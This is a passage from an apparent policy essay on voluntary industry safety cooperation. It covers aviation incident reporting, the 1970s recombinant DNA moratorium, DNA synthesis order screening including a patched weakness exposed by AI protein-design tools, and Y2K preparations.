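The center has developed guidance on safety management, collected incident reports from its members and accredited the firms that audit them. Federal rules adopted in 2013 required offshore operators to have accredited outside auditors examine their safety systems. The center's annual reports combine members' figures without comparing them with those of other companies, so they can't show whether membership made anyone safer. Blowouts like Macondo are also too rare for the kind of test that economists applied to Responsible Care. Membership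 remained voluntary, so a company could get a drilling permit without joining the center, although it did need access to a capping stack.

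## Aviation: from accident investigation to shared near-miss reports

On the morning of 1 December 1974, Trans World Airlines (TWA) flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. According to a partial transcript on the aviation website Code7700, the crew reported that they were level at 7,000 feet, and the controller then cleared them for the approach. The pilots thought this allowed them to descend to 1,800 feet, but that minimum altitude applied only closer to the airport. The plane hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard.

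Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. United had recently started a programme that let employees report safety problems anonymously, and the pilots used it to report that the approach chart was ambiguous. According to CALLBACK's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), United alerted its other pilots, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), also heard about the incident. But nobody had a reliable way to pass such a warning on to every airline. TWA's pilots didn't know about United's near miss, just as the operators at Three Mile Island didn't know about the incident at Davis-Besse.

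### Why the reports go to NASA

In May 1975, the FAA announced a confidential system for reporting incidents. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences, so a pilot who admitted a mistake would be giving evidence to the agency that could punish it. Incident reporting for AI may have the same problem. In August 1975, the FAA agreed that NASA, which had no power over pilots, would collect and analyse the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants immunity, while NASA sets its policies and runs it.

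Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and ground staff can send in reports. Federal rules bar the FAA from using these reports to take action against the people who wrote them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, such as from radar, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension if it was inadvertent and the pilot has had no other violation in the past five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

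This gives people a selfish reason to share what they know. A warning mainly helps other crews, so a busy pilot might not bother to write one, but the report also protects the pilot's licence.

The National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), its final report on the Washington collision of January 2025, describes how NASA handles near-miss reports. Specialists read each one and alert the organisations concerned if the hazard is urgent. Analysts then combine reports about the same event, remove anything that could identify the people involved, and add the result to a public database. NASA also publishes newsletters that airlines use in training, and holds monthly calls about safety problems. By mid-1996, it had handled more than 338,000 reports and, by its own account, had never revealed who sent one. Its recent alerts at that time concerned confusing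 taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana and false terrain warnings near one in California.

NASA cannot make anyone fix a problem. Voluntary reports are also a poor guide to how often something happens, because pilots may not notice a close call or may not think it worth reporting. Some groups also report more than others. In March 1996, airline pilots sent 1,815 of the 2,568 reports, and controllers sent 83.

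### Agreeing on fixes before the next crash

Between July 1994 and January 1997, American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. Bozin's *Commercial Aviation Safety Team* recounts that the airlines' trade association, Boeing and the main pilots' union formed a joint safety group in January 1997. The next month, a White House commission set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 percent in ten years. The industry group joined with the FAA and other agencies and unions to form the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). They formed CAST in reaction to past accidents, but meant to use it to prevent future ones.

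Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, described the group's methods in AeroSafety World (2007). Industry and government each supply a co-chair, and members send officials senior enough to commit their organisations. Participation is voluntary, but once the group agrees on a measure, every member should carry it out. Members cannot share another member's sensitive data without permission.

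CAST began with the kinds of accident that killed the most people, including flying a sound aircraft into the ground, as the TWA crew had done. One team studied ten such crashes, listed what had gone wrong at each step, and proposed 106 possible remedies. A second team assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable and quick enough, and turned the best into projects with assigned tasks and deadlines. A permanent group of analysts compared projects across all the accident types so that money would go where it reduced risk most.

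By October 2007, CAST had completed 40 of its 65 projects. Its analysts estimated that the programme would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year in accident costs.

The first projects still relied on past accidents. CAST later added incidents, and since about 2007 the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) programme has combined pilots' reports, flight recordings and radar data. A contractor, the MITRE Corporation, removes the names and lets each airline compare itself with the rest.

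The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) gives the example of cockpit systems that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground. Airlines learned from shared data, without a crash, that these systems sometimes gave alarms when there was no danger and that pilots were starting to ignore them. Analysts worked out the causes, CAST agreed on two remedies, and reports of nuisance alarms fell.

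### The 83 percent

The FAA says the fatality risk of American commercial aviation fell by 83 percent from 1998 to 2008, but it doesn't explain the calculation. No passenger died in an accident on an American scheduled airline in 1998, so the figure can't come from comparing those two years alone. The baseline is probably an average for the years before CAST started work.

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) measures risk in "full planeload equivalents" rather than deaths. A crash that kills everyone aboard counts as one and a crash that kills a tenth of them counts as 0.1, whatever the size of the plane. The 65 accidents in that period added up to 13.9 planeloads.

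Matthews's lower figure of 73 percent, for the period up to 2007, came from a model. CAST's analysts took the accidents of earlier years, weighted them by severity, and estimated how likely each safety project was to have prevented each one. As an invented example, suppose there had been two crashes, each with a weight of one. If new warning equipment had a 90 percent chance of preventing the first, and better training had a 50 percent chance of preventing the second, the projects would have removed 1.4 of the 2 units of risk, or 70 percent. The result depends on the analysts' judgement and cannot account for new kinds of accident. The 83 percent figure seems to describe what actually happened, which includes the effects of everything else that changed besides the safety projects.

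Worldwide, the risk of dying on a flight also fell by about half, from one death per 1.3 million boardings in 1988–1997 to one per 2.7 million in 1998–2007, according to figures from the statistician Arnold Barnett reported by MIT News. The FAA's figure implies that the American risk fell further, to 17 percent of its earlier level. The worldwide trend therefore leaves much of the American improvement unexplained, but the comparison is rough. There was an unusually bad run of crashes just before CAST, so some improvement was likely even if nobody had done anything. The two figures also measure risk differently, and Barnett (2007), in *Measure for Measure*, wrote that there was no consensus on the best way to measure it.

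The FAA gives part of the credit to new aircraft and regulations. Terrain warning equipment probably made a large contribution. An article in AeroSafety World (2009) stated that no plane with a working modern system had ever flown into the ground under its pilots' control. CAST promoted this equipment, but the FAA also made it compulsory, so it is hard to tell how much cooperation added. For almost 16 years after a commuter plane crashed near Buffalo in February 2009, no American passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one passenger.

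### The Boeing 737 MAX

That record leaves out two crashes of the American-built Boeing 737 MAX because both planes belonged to foreign airlines. In October 2018, a new 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. In March 2019, another, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed and killed 157. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had left this software out of the pilots' manuals.

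Shared airline data could hardly have exposed the flaw before the first crash, because the aircraft had been in service for less than 18 months and the software caused trouble only when a sensor failed. The airlines also didn't know the system existed, though Boeing's engineers knew how it worked.

The one near miss came the day before the Lion Air crash, when another crew had the same failure in the same plane, switched off the motor that was moving the tail, and landed safely. They recorded some of the faulty readings in the maintenance log, but not that they had switched off the motor. Even a perfect reporting system would have had only hours to warn other crews.

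There were more than four months in which to prevent the second crash, and by then ignorance was no longer the main problem. In November 2018, the FAA told airlines how crews should respond to the failure. That month, an American captain used ASRS to complain that the manual was badly inadequate. An internal FAA analysis estimated that without a fix, the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA still let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. Grounding a new aircraft would have been very expensive, and officials expected that pilots who knew about the fault could handle it.

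### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, beside Washington's Reagan National airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was flying south along a charted route that passed under the approach to runway 33. A helicopter at the route's 200-foot ceiling would pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane if it kept to the eastern shore, and closer if it strayed from the shore. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

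Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, described to Congress the last two minutes before the collision. One controller was handling both planes and helicopters, 12 aircraft in all, although enough staff were present to divide the work. He told the helicopter crew about the jet, but poor reception cut out the word "circling", which meant that the jet was turning towards the other runway. The crew said they could see the plane and asked to keep clear of it by eye. The controller agreed, as controllers there often did. He later told them to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button, which blocked the instruction.

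Jennifer Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of the FAA. Six weeks after the collision, she announced that planes and helicopters had come close to each other near the airport 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. FlightGlobal (2025) quoted her as saying that the FAA "could have used" the data at any time.

The number includes every time a plane and a helicopter were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. These encounters amounted to 1.6 percent of the airport's commercial flights, and in many of them the pilots may have been watching each other and keeping safely apart. In 85 of them, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. That is still about two a month, at an airport where one pilot's error could kill dozens of people.

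The figures that people did watch were reassuring. Airliners carry a system that orders the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely. Near Reagan National, it gave 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the system does not give these orders below 900 feet during descent, where too many would be false, so it gave none where helicopters passed under landing planes. It does give a simpler traffic alert at lower altitudes, but about half of the commercial aircraft using the airport did not record those alerts for analysis.

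Pilots had also filed 85 reports about close calls with helicopters there between February 2020 and October 2024. These were easy to miss because they made up only about one in 190 of the 16,116 reports that airline employees filed about the airport in that period. Some of the 85 described helicopters above their permitted altitude and poor communication with controllers. Investigators found both problems again after the collision.

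The FAA could have used radar data to measure how common the problem was, but it had no standard definition of "too close" and did not routinely add up the encounters. One of its computer systems flagged 874 potentially risky events around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Staff reviewed them one by one, mostly to see whether anyone had broken a rule, and classified none as a near collision. A pilot who has agreed to keep clear by eye can pass very close to another aircraft without breaking any rule, so a search for violations could miss the danger in a procedure that everyone was following.

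Other organisations saw even less. The airline, PSA, took part in ASIAS but had no access to the radar measurements, and it waited three to six months for the shared data it did receive. The Army did not take part. Its own system held no near-miss reports from the Washington area, and the Army did not analyse its helicopters' flight recordings for safety because nobody had funded the work. Helicopter operators often did not know they had set off alarms in airliners, and one that found out changed its procedures.

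Some control tower staff had recognised the danger before the accident. After a near miss in 2013, they formed a group to work on helicopter traffic. The group marked danger spots, including the place where the aircraft later collided, and proposed changes to the charts. NTSB investigators found that the proposals met resistance within the FAA's air traffic organisation. The FAA also could not show that it had carried out the yearly reviews of the route that its own rules required. A former tower employee told investigators that managers discouraged reports because the reports made the tower look bad, and that she suffered retaliation after raising concerns.

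The NTSB found that the probable cause included the FAA's failure to review the data and act on recommendations, the position of the route, and too much reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other.

This failure was harder to correct because the FAA both regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. Price (2026) points out in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the FAA requires airlines to share information about hazards with outsiders who could help, but that its guidance for its own controllers contains no such requirement. An FAA inspector can increase surveillance of an airline that ignores a risk CAST has identified, but nobody with similar power was pressing the air traffic organisation to change the helicopter route.

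Confidentiality also restricts outsiders' access to the data. Under a 2012 agreement, the NTSB can request ASIAS data only in connection with a particular airline accident, and needs the approval of the programme's board. There is a good reason for the restriction, since airlines might share less if they expected investigators or the press to search their records. But it also prevents the independent agency best placed to criticise the FAA from searching the airlines' shared data for risks before an accident.

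The FAA acted quickly after the accident. On 11 March 2025, the NTSB urged it to close that part of the route whenever planes were using the runway, and three days later the FAA removed that part from the charts altogether. In its final report, the NTSB also asked the FAA to define what counts as a close encounter, publish a database of close encounters, and promptly tell the operators involved. The FAA has since used radar data to look for similar conflicts at other airports with helicopter routes.

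Similar encounters still happen. On 24 March 2026, a United Airlines jet with 168 people aboard came dangerously close to a military helicopter while landing at John Wayne Airport in California, according to *‘That Was Not Good’* (2026). This time the pilots saw the helicopter, and they levelled off when their collision alarm sounded.

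## Genetic engineering: limits agreed before an accident

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material that combines pieces from different organisms. The technique was about two years old and had harmed nobody. Biologists stopped, met seven months later to agree on precautions, and then resumed most of the work. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA also adopted security checks before anyone was known to have turned their products into a weapon.

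### The halt of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists objected that altered bacteria might escape and infect people, and Berg postponed the work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues found an easy way to copy foreign genes in the same bacterium, which meant many laboratories could do such experiments. Scientists who heard the results at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the academy asked Berg for help.

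Berg's group met at MIT in April 1974, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, and published its appeal in Science that July. In that letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) admitted that they were worried about a possible risk and had few data. They asked for a halt to only two kinds of experiment, which Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes as those with animal tumour viruses and those that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

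Time magazine found only one precedent for the 1974 halt. In 1939, a handful of physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic research that might help Germany, but the attempt soon failed because a French team published anyway. Many scientists protested the 1974 halt, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine. This is probably close to the truth, although nobody inspected laboratories to check.

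Several circumstances made the halt easier to observe. Cohen and Boyer, who had the biggest lead in the new technique, signed the letter and so gave up some of that lead. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most depended on the same government agencies for money. A scientist who broke the halt could hardly have gained from it without publishing, which would have revealed the breach. The signatories had also promised an international meeting early the next year, so everyone could expect the halt to be short.

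### What Asilomar decided

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Published counts of the scientists range from 134 to 150, and some lawyers and journalists also attended. Many of the scientists doubted that there was any danger, and some wanted no restrictions. On the evening before the vote, the lawyers warned them that a researcher whose organisms made someone ill could face a ruinous lawsuit, which seems to have made them take the decision more seriously.

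The participants replaced the halt with a sliding scale of precautions. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules*, wrote that the precautions for each experiment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible. The safest experiments would need only ordinary good laboratory practice. The most dangerous permitted experiments would take place behind air locks, at low pressure so that air flowed in rather than out, and researchers would change their clothes and shower. A few experiments remained off limits, including those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

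Walls and air locks fail when people make mistakes, so the participants also wanted researchers to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. For some experiments, the federal rules that followed required that no more than one in 100 million of the bacteria be able to maintain the foreign DNA under natural conditions. If a technician spilled a flask containing a billion of them, about ten might do so. Breeding such a strain was harder than expected, and researchers who needed one waited almost two years, until the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, certified the first in late 1976.

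### Government guidelines, and companies outside them

The NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopaedia entry, describes the Asilomar recommendations as the model for the guidelines, but the NIH made the rules stricter in places. The guidelines covered NIH-funded research, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grant. Within 16 months of the conference, Asilomar's voluntary agreement therefore had an effective sanction, which Responsible Care lacked.

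The guidelines did not cover companies spending their own money, but most companies said they followed them anyway. In 1977 Congress was considering more than a dozen bills to regulate the field, and the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had already halted some of the work at Harvard and MIT. Companies therefore had good reason to show that a law was unnecessary, the motive that Maxwell and colleagues describe. They also risked liability, because a court might treat a breach of the guidelines as negligence. And the new biotechnology firms relied on university scientists, who had to obey the rules in their own laboratories. None of the bills passed. In 1980 the NIH set up a voluntary review scheme for company projects, but it had no power to inspect companies that didn't take part.

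In the race to make human insulin in bacteria, the rules burdened some competitors much more than others. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed the results and repeated the work, and the incident led to a Senate hearing. In 1978 a Harvard group flew to a British government laboratory at Porton Down, a former germ warfare centre, because it needed a high-containment room. The company Genentech complied with the rules but faced lighter ones because it built its insulin genes chemically instead of copying them from human tissue, and it was the first to make human insulin in bacteria.

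### Relaxing the limits

The guidelines were strictest when scientists knew least about the risks. In June 1977, specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that adding foreign DNA was very unlikely to make the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* capable of causing an epidemic, because the strain had lost too many of the traits it would need. NIH scientists then tested the original fear directly by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice in a high-containment laboratory. They found that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

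The NIH relaxed its guidelines in stages from the end of 1978. By the early 1980s most experiments needed only the lowest level of precaution or fell outside the rules. This is close to Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to reverse. The NIH could loosen the rules by amending a document, whereas if the rules had been a law, Congress would have had to pass another one. The scale of precautions also let researchers carry out the safer experiments while they gathered evidence about the others, which a complete ban would have prevented.

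Berg wrote in 2008 that nobody had documented any harm to public health from recombinant DNA. Either the precautions worked or there was never much to prevent, and the later experiments support the second explanation, at least for the ordinary work of the 1970s. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, soon decided that the alarm had been a mistake. But nobody had done those experiments in 1974, and the halt delayed most laboratories by only a few months. Reducing even a small chance of an epidemic would have justified that delay. The stricter rules of 1976 are harder to defend, since they lasted longer and evidence against them was already accumulating.

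### Who was not at the table

Critics have complained ever since that a small circle of scientists, most of them eager to use the technique, decided how dangerous it was. The organisers picked the participants. Few specialists in public health or infection attended, although such specialists later supplied some of the best evidence that the danger was small. Technicians and people who lived near the laboratories had no say. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

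Berg replied that altering human genes was a distant prospect in 1975, while the safety of experiments already under way was urgent and something scientists were competent to judge. This is a fair defence, because a four-day meeting with a wider agenda might have produced no agreement at all. It is a weaker defence for leaving out weapons, because the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make them. An agreement among well-meaning scientists could not have stopped that programme, but leaving out deliberate misuse encouraged people to think of biological safety mainly as preventing accidents.

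About 300 people, including ethicists, social scientists and security experts, met at Asilomar in February 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 meeting. They discussed much of what the first meeting had left out, and their subjects included weapons, artificial intelligence and organisms meant for release into the environment. Groups of participants wrote separate appeals, which they called "entreaties", rather than agreeing on one set of rules. This wider range of people considered more of the problem, but their appeals were less definite than the 1975 statement, and no single funder could turn them into conditions on a grant.

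The meeting also discussed mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use. Two months earlier, 38 scientists had recommended in Science that nobody create mirror bacteria, because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Some of these scientists had been working towards making them. As in 1974, the people best placed to do the work asked for it to stop. The organisms were probably still at least a decade away.

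### Checking orders for DNA

Since 1999, companies have sold DNA to order. A customer sends a sequence over the internet, and the company assembles the molecule and mails it. In *Double-Edged DNA* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2010), Tucker counted about 50 companies making gene-length pieces, mainly in the United States, Germany and China. Scientists use this DNA to develop vaccines and medicines, but an attacker might use it to obtain a virus that governments keep locked up.

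To reduce this risk, companies screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the requested sequence with known pathogen and toxin genes. If it finds a close match, a biologist looks at what the sequence does, and staff check who the customer is and whether the stated purpose makes sense. In July 2009, for example, a Japanese government laboratory ordered part of the genome of a newly discovered haemorrhagic fever virus from Blue Heron Biotechnology, a company near Seattle. Blue Heron looked into the order, concluded it was legitimate, and filled it.

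When Tucker wrote, Blue Heron's screening had flagged many orders, nearly all for vaccine development or basic research, but had never found a malicious customer. This may mean that few malicious buyers have tried to order, or that the checks put them off.

The companies had some warning before they acted. Blue Heron at first checked only its customers, and began checking the orders too after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. Scientists then rebuilt poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and the 1918 influenza virus in 2005. In 2006 the Guardian newspaper ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. The companies' cooperation was still proactive, because nobody had attacked anyone with synthetic DNA, but attacks with other weapons had made the danger easier to imagine.

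Seven companies formed the first industry group in the summer of 2006. By October 2007 they had worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. But the group depended on volunteers and gradually stopped functioning.

### The contest of 2009

In April 2007, five small German companies founded the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB) and began drafting a code of conduct. *The New Self-Governance* (Maurer, 2017) presents this as an attempt to fill a gap left by the American government, which had been discussing rules for years without issuing any. The members agreed on a process in which biologists with doctorates would study some orders for up to two hours. Maurer calls this a significant burden in an industry whose average order was worth $10,000.

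In mid-2009 the two largest suppliers, DNA2.0 of California and Geneart of Germany, made a cheaper proposal. Software would check every order against a predefined list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would update often, and no biologist would examine the close matches. Maurer attributes the proposal to an American trade association, but Tucker and Lok both name the two companies, Lok in a November 2009 news report, *Gene-makers put forward security standards*. The journal Nature reported that a "standards war" had broken out.

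Other companies objected that the automated system would be less capable than the screening they already did, and by September its supporters had backed down. Early in November, the IASB finalised its stricter code at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. AstraZeneca, one of the industry's biggest customers, sent an observer, who made clear that the company wanted suppliers to screen but avoided endorsing any particular level of effort. The five German members adopted the code, and at least one Chinese supplier soon did too (Maurer says two did), presumably to keep its Western customers.

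Geneart, Blue Heron and others held back, telling Lok that their practices were already close to the code. But according to Tucker, they did not want to leave technical decisions to an expert group that did not answer to them. Two weeks after the Cambridge meeting, Geneart, DNA2.0, Blue Heron, Integrated DNA Technologies and GenScript announced their own International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), with a protocol they had written in secret.

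The protocol was almost the same as the code it competed with, and it kept the human experts. The companies that had wanted stricter screening therefore got it, but the largest companies gained control over how the rules would develop. Smaller firms that had helped draft the IASB code in an open process would have no say in the new protocol unless they joined the consortium.

Late in November the US government published its own draft guidelines, asking companies to check customers. The guidelines' method for checking orders was weaker than either industry standard because it covered only organisms and toxins on an official list. Maurer writes that the government adopted this cheaper approach under heavy lobbying from the American firms. Executives then argued that they were already doing more than the government wanted, and talks on better private standards largely ended.

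Maurer's version needs some caution because he helped write the IASB code, and his source for the end of the talks is Markus Fischer, its chief architect. Tucker explains the government's choice less suspiciously, saying officials mainly wanted to stop terrorists from using mail order to get round existing controls on the listed organisms. A State Department official had also told Lok, before the draft appeared, that it would resemble the IASB code. But Tucker reports that a participant at a January 2010 workshop shared Maurer's worry, warning that a weak official standard would lead careful companies to lower their own standards to match. A government can evidently weaken industry self-governance by asking for less than the industry has already agreed to do.

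### Why competitors screened at all

Tucker argued that free-riding was a smaller problem here than in most industries, because screening was cheap and the market for suspicious orders was too small to support a company. Maurer, however, claimed that expert review was a burden. If a biologist costs $100 an hour, two hours of review adds $200, or 2 percent, to a $10,000 order. If one order in 20 needs such a review, the average cost is $10 an order, or 0.1 percent. On these rough assumptions, Tucker seems closer to the truth for 2009. But DNA has become much cheaper since then. If the average order fell to $500 and the review still cost the same, screening would take 2 percent of revenue, enough to matter in a business that competes hard on price.

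Large customers gave suppliers another reason to screen. AstraZeneca already required its suppliers to do so. Maurer points out that such customers need not be unanimous to set a standard for the whole industry. Suppose a supplier must sell $20 million of DNA a year to cover its laboratory and equipment. If the customers who don't care about screening spend only $15 million between them, no supplier can survive on their orders alone, so every supplier has to screen. If they spend $60 million, as many as three suppliers can ignore the standard. Cheaper equipment also makes the standard easier to ignore, because it lowers the sales a supplier needs to survive.

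Pharmaceutical companies cared about DNA screening because a disaster could lead to sweeping regulation of their industry, as accidents had in others. In *Industry Self-Governance and National Security*, Engelhardt and Maurer modeled customers who fear such a backlash and found that this fear was never an adequate substitute for making suppliers pay for the full harm. They also observed that idealistic executives, especially at small companies, drove the campaign for screening. One would not expect this from the profit motive alone, since small companies usually find compliance harder to afford.

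### The consortium and the firms outside it

Under the 2009 protocol, members of the IGSC compare the complete sequence of every gene order with international databases. They refuse to make an infectious virus or working toxin on the official American list of dangerous agents. If a sequence is linked to disease but is not a complete listed agent, an expert reviews the order and staff look more closely at the customer. Members must refuse suspicious orders, report them to the FBI or another police force, and keep their records for at least eight years.

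The founders claimed about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to their announcement, *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, published by ATUM (formerly DNA2.0). The industry has changed a great deal since 2009, though writers often repeat the figure as if it were current. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from the American research consortium EBRC. Companies had to show that they could screen orders before they joined, but nobody tested them again afterwards. The IASB had considered sending companies fake dangerous orders to see whether they caught them, which would have been a much better test.

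An attacker needs only one supplier and can look for one that doesn't screen. Eighty percent coverage is therefore less reassuring than it would be for pollution, most of which would go away if the companies producing 80 percent of it cleaned up. The firms outside the consortium matter far more than their sales suggest. Some of them screen anyway, and others are small companies that may struggle to afford it. The consortium cannot compel any of them to join. It also has trouble warning them, since companies are reluctant to share information about refused customers for commercial and antitrust reasons.

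### The slow arrival of binding rules

A federal advisory board recommended compulsory screening in December 2006. Officials chose voluntary guidelines instead, partly because they feared that binding rules would slow research and send business to foreign suppliers. The government issued the final guidelines in 2010. In *Voluntary Weapons Control*, van der Kley (2026) suggests a more basic reason for governments' lack of interest, which is that biological weapons have traditionally been ineffective on the battlefield, so few states have felt much need to regulate the technologies that could produce them.

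In 2024 the Biden administration announced that researchers spending federal money would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. In May 2025, soon after the requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the policy. They missed his 90-day deadline but have since issued a replacement. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, published by NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, calls the new policy a workable system for federally funded science and urges Congress to cover other buyers.

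Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act on 29 January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Secretary to require every gene synthesis provider to screen orders and customers, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support for such rules in both parties and in the industry, but warns that congressional gridlock could stop them. She also thinks foreign suppliers might adopt American rules to keep access to American customers, much as Chinese companies seem to have done in 2009.

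The industry's support is unusual. Gammack, an industry executive, writes in *It's not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* that DNA suppliers want national standards and penalties for suppliers that ignore them. Companies that already pay for screening would gain if their competitors had to pay too. Established suppliers might also use a demanding standard to keep newcomers out, as Engelhardt and Maurer's model suggests. Neither motive makes the rules a bad idea, but the second is a reason not to let the large suppliers decide how demanding the rules should be. The government would also have to define which sequences are dangerous. Otherwise a cautious supplier would lose legitimate customers, and a permissive one could be penalised for a judgement that experts disagree about.

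### Repairing a weakness before announcing it

In October 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing for an AI safety workshop at the University of Washington. They found that AI tools for designing proteins could produce versions of a hazardous protein that screening software failed to recognise. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that a biosecurity official from the National Security Council saw their paper at the workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

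They kept the details confidential and brought in the people who could fix the weakness. The eventual authors included employees of Integrated DNA Technologies and Twist Bioscience, which compete to sell synthetic DNA, and of Battelle, RTX BBN and Aclid, which make competing screening software. *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz's page on the work, says the team tested screening methods with four commercial DNA synthesis companies and developed patches. Similarly, computer security researchers who find a flaw tell the software's makers first and the public once a fix is available.

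Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues described the weakness and its repair in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science on 2 October 2025, two years after the discovery. The researchers had generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins on a computer, and thousands had passed the original checks. The updated software caught most of them but still missed a small fraction, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The team did not make the proteins, so the tests could not show how many of the designs would have been harmful.

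The repair went well partly because each company had little to gain from keeping the fix to itself. If one supplier's screening had failed, the reputation of all the others would have suffered. The people who needed to cooperate were also few and often knew one another. *How to secure the DNA supply chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security. Because the field is so small, the team could spread a confidential warning quickly, but the same few specialists must also find the next weakness.

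The patch doesn't help if a company hasn't installed it or doesn't screen its orders. It works by recognising altered versions of proteins already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said the harder task ahead is to predict which entirely new proteins might cause harm, whether someone designs them by accident or on purpose.

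## The year 2000 computer problem: cooperation against a known deadline

During the 1990s, companies and governments searched their computers for the millennium bug, or Y2K, a fault that would appear in full on 1 January 2000. They repaired or replaced a great many systems, and the date passed with little trouble. People have argued ever since about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one.

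The fault came from writing years with two digits. Programmers in the 1960s did this because computer storage was expensive, and the practice continued after storage became cheaper. Suppose a pension system works out ages by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. For a woman born in 1960, it calculates 99 − 60 = 39 in 1999. A year later it calculates 00 − 60 = −60. The program might stop, reject her record, or drop the minus sign, treat her as 60, and start paying her a pension at 40. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) gives an early case from 1992, when Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds at the age of 104 because her birth year was on file as 88.

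The most lasting repair was to convert programs and data to four-digit years. A cheaper one, called windowing, kept two digits but had the program read 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. Firms that exchanged data had to agree on the cut-off. If a bank's program read 25 as 2025 and its customer's program read it as 1925, their repairs would create a new error.

### How industries worked together

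President Clinton set up the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, chaired by John Koskinen, in February 1998. There was too little time to write new regulations for every industry, so the Council relied on working groups for different parts of the economy. It had over 25 of these groups, according to *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, a January 1999 report from GAO, Congress's audit office. The Department of Energy, for instance, worked with the American Petroleum Institute on oil.

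The groups exchanged repair methods and lessons from their work. Industries also began to check one another. Banks assessed the telephone companies, and telephone companies assessed the power companies, according to the final report of the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). Once these assessments began to appear, companies could see that repairing their own systems would not be enough.

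Some organizations faced penalties if they failed to prepare. Visa, then a consortium of about 20,000 banks, found that 10 percent of card terminals could not handle cards expiring after 1999, and prepared to fine member banks every month until they fixed their terminals. By 1997, most audit firms had warned clients that auditors could not approve their accounts without proof that their critical systems were safe.

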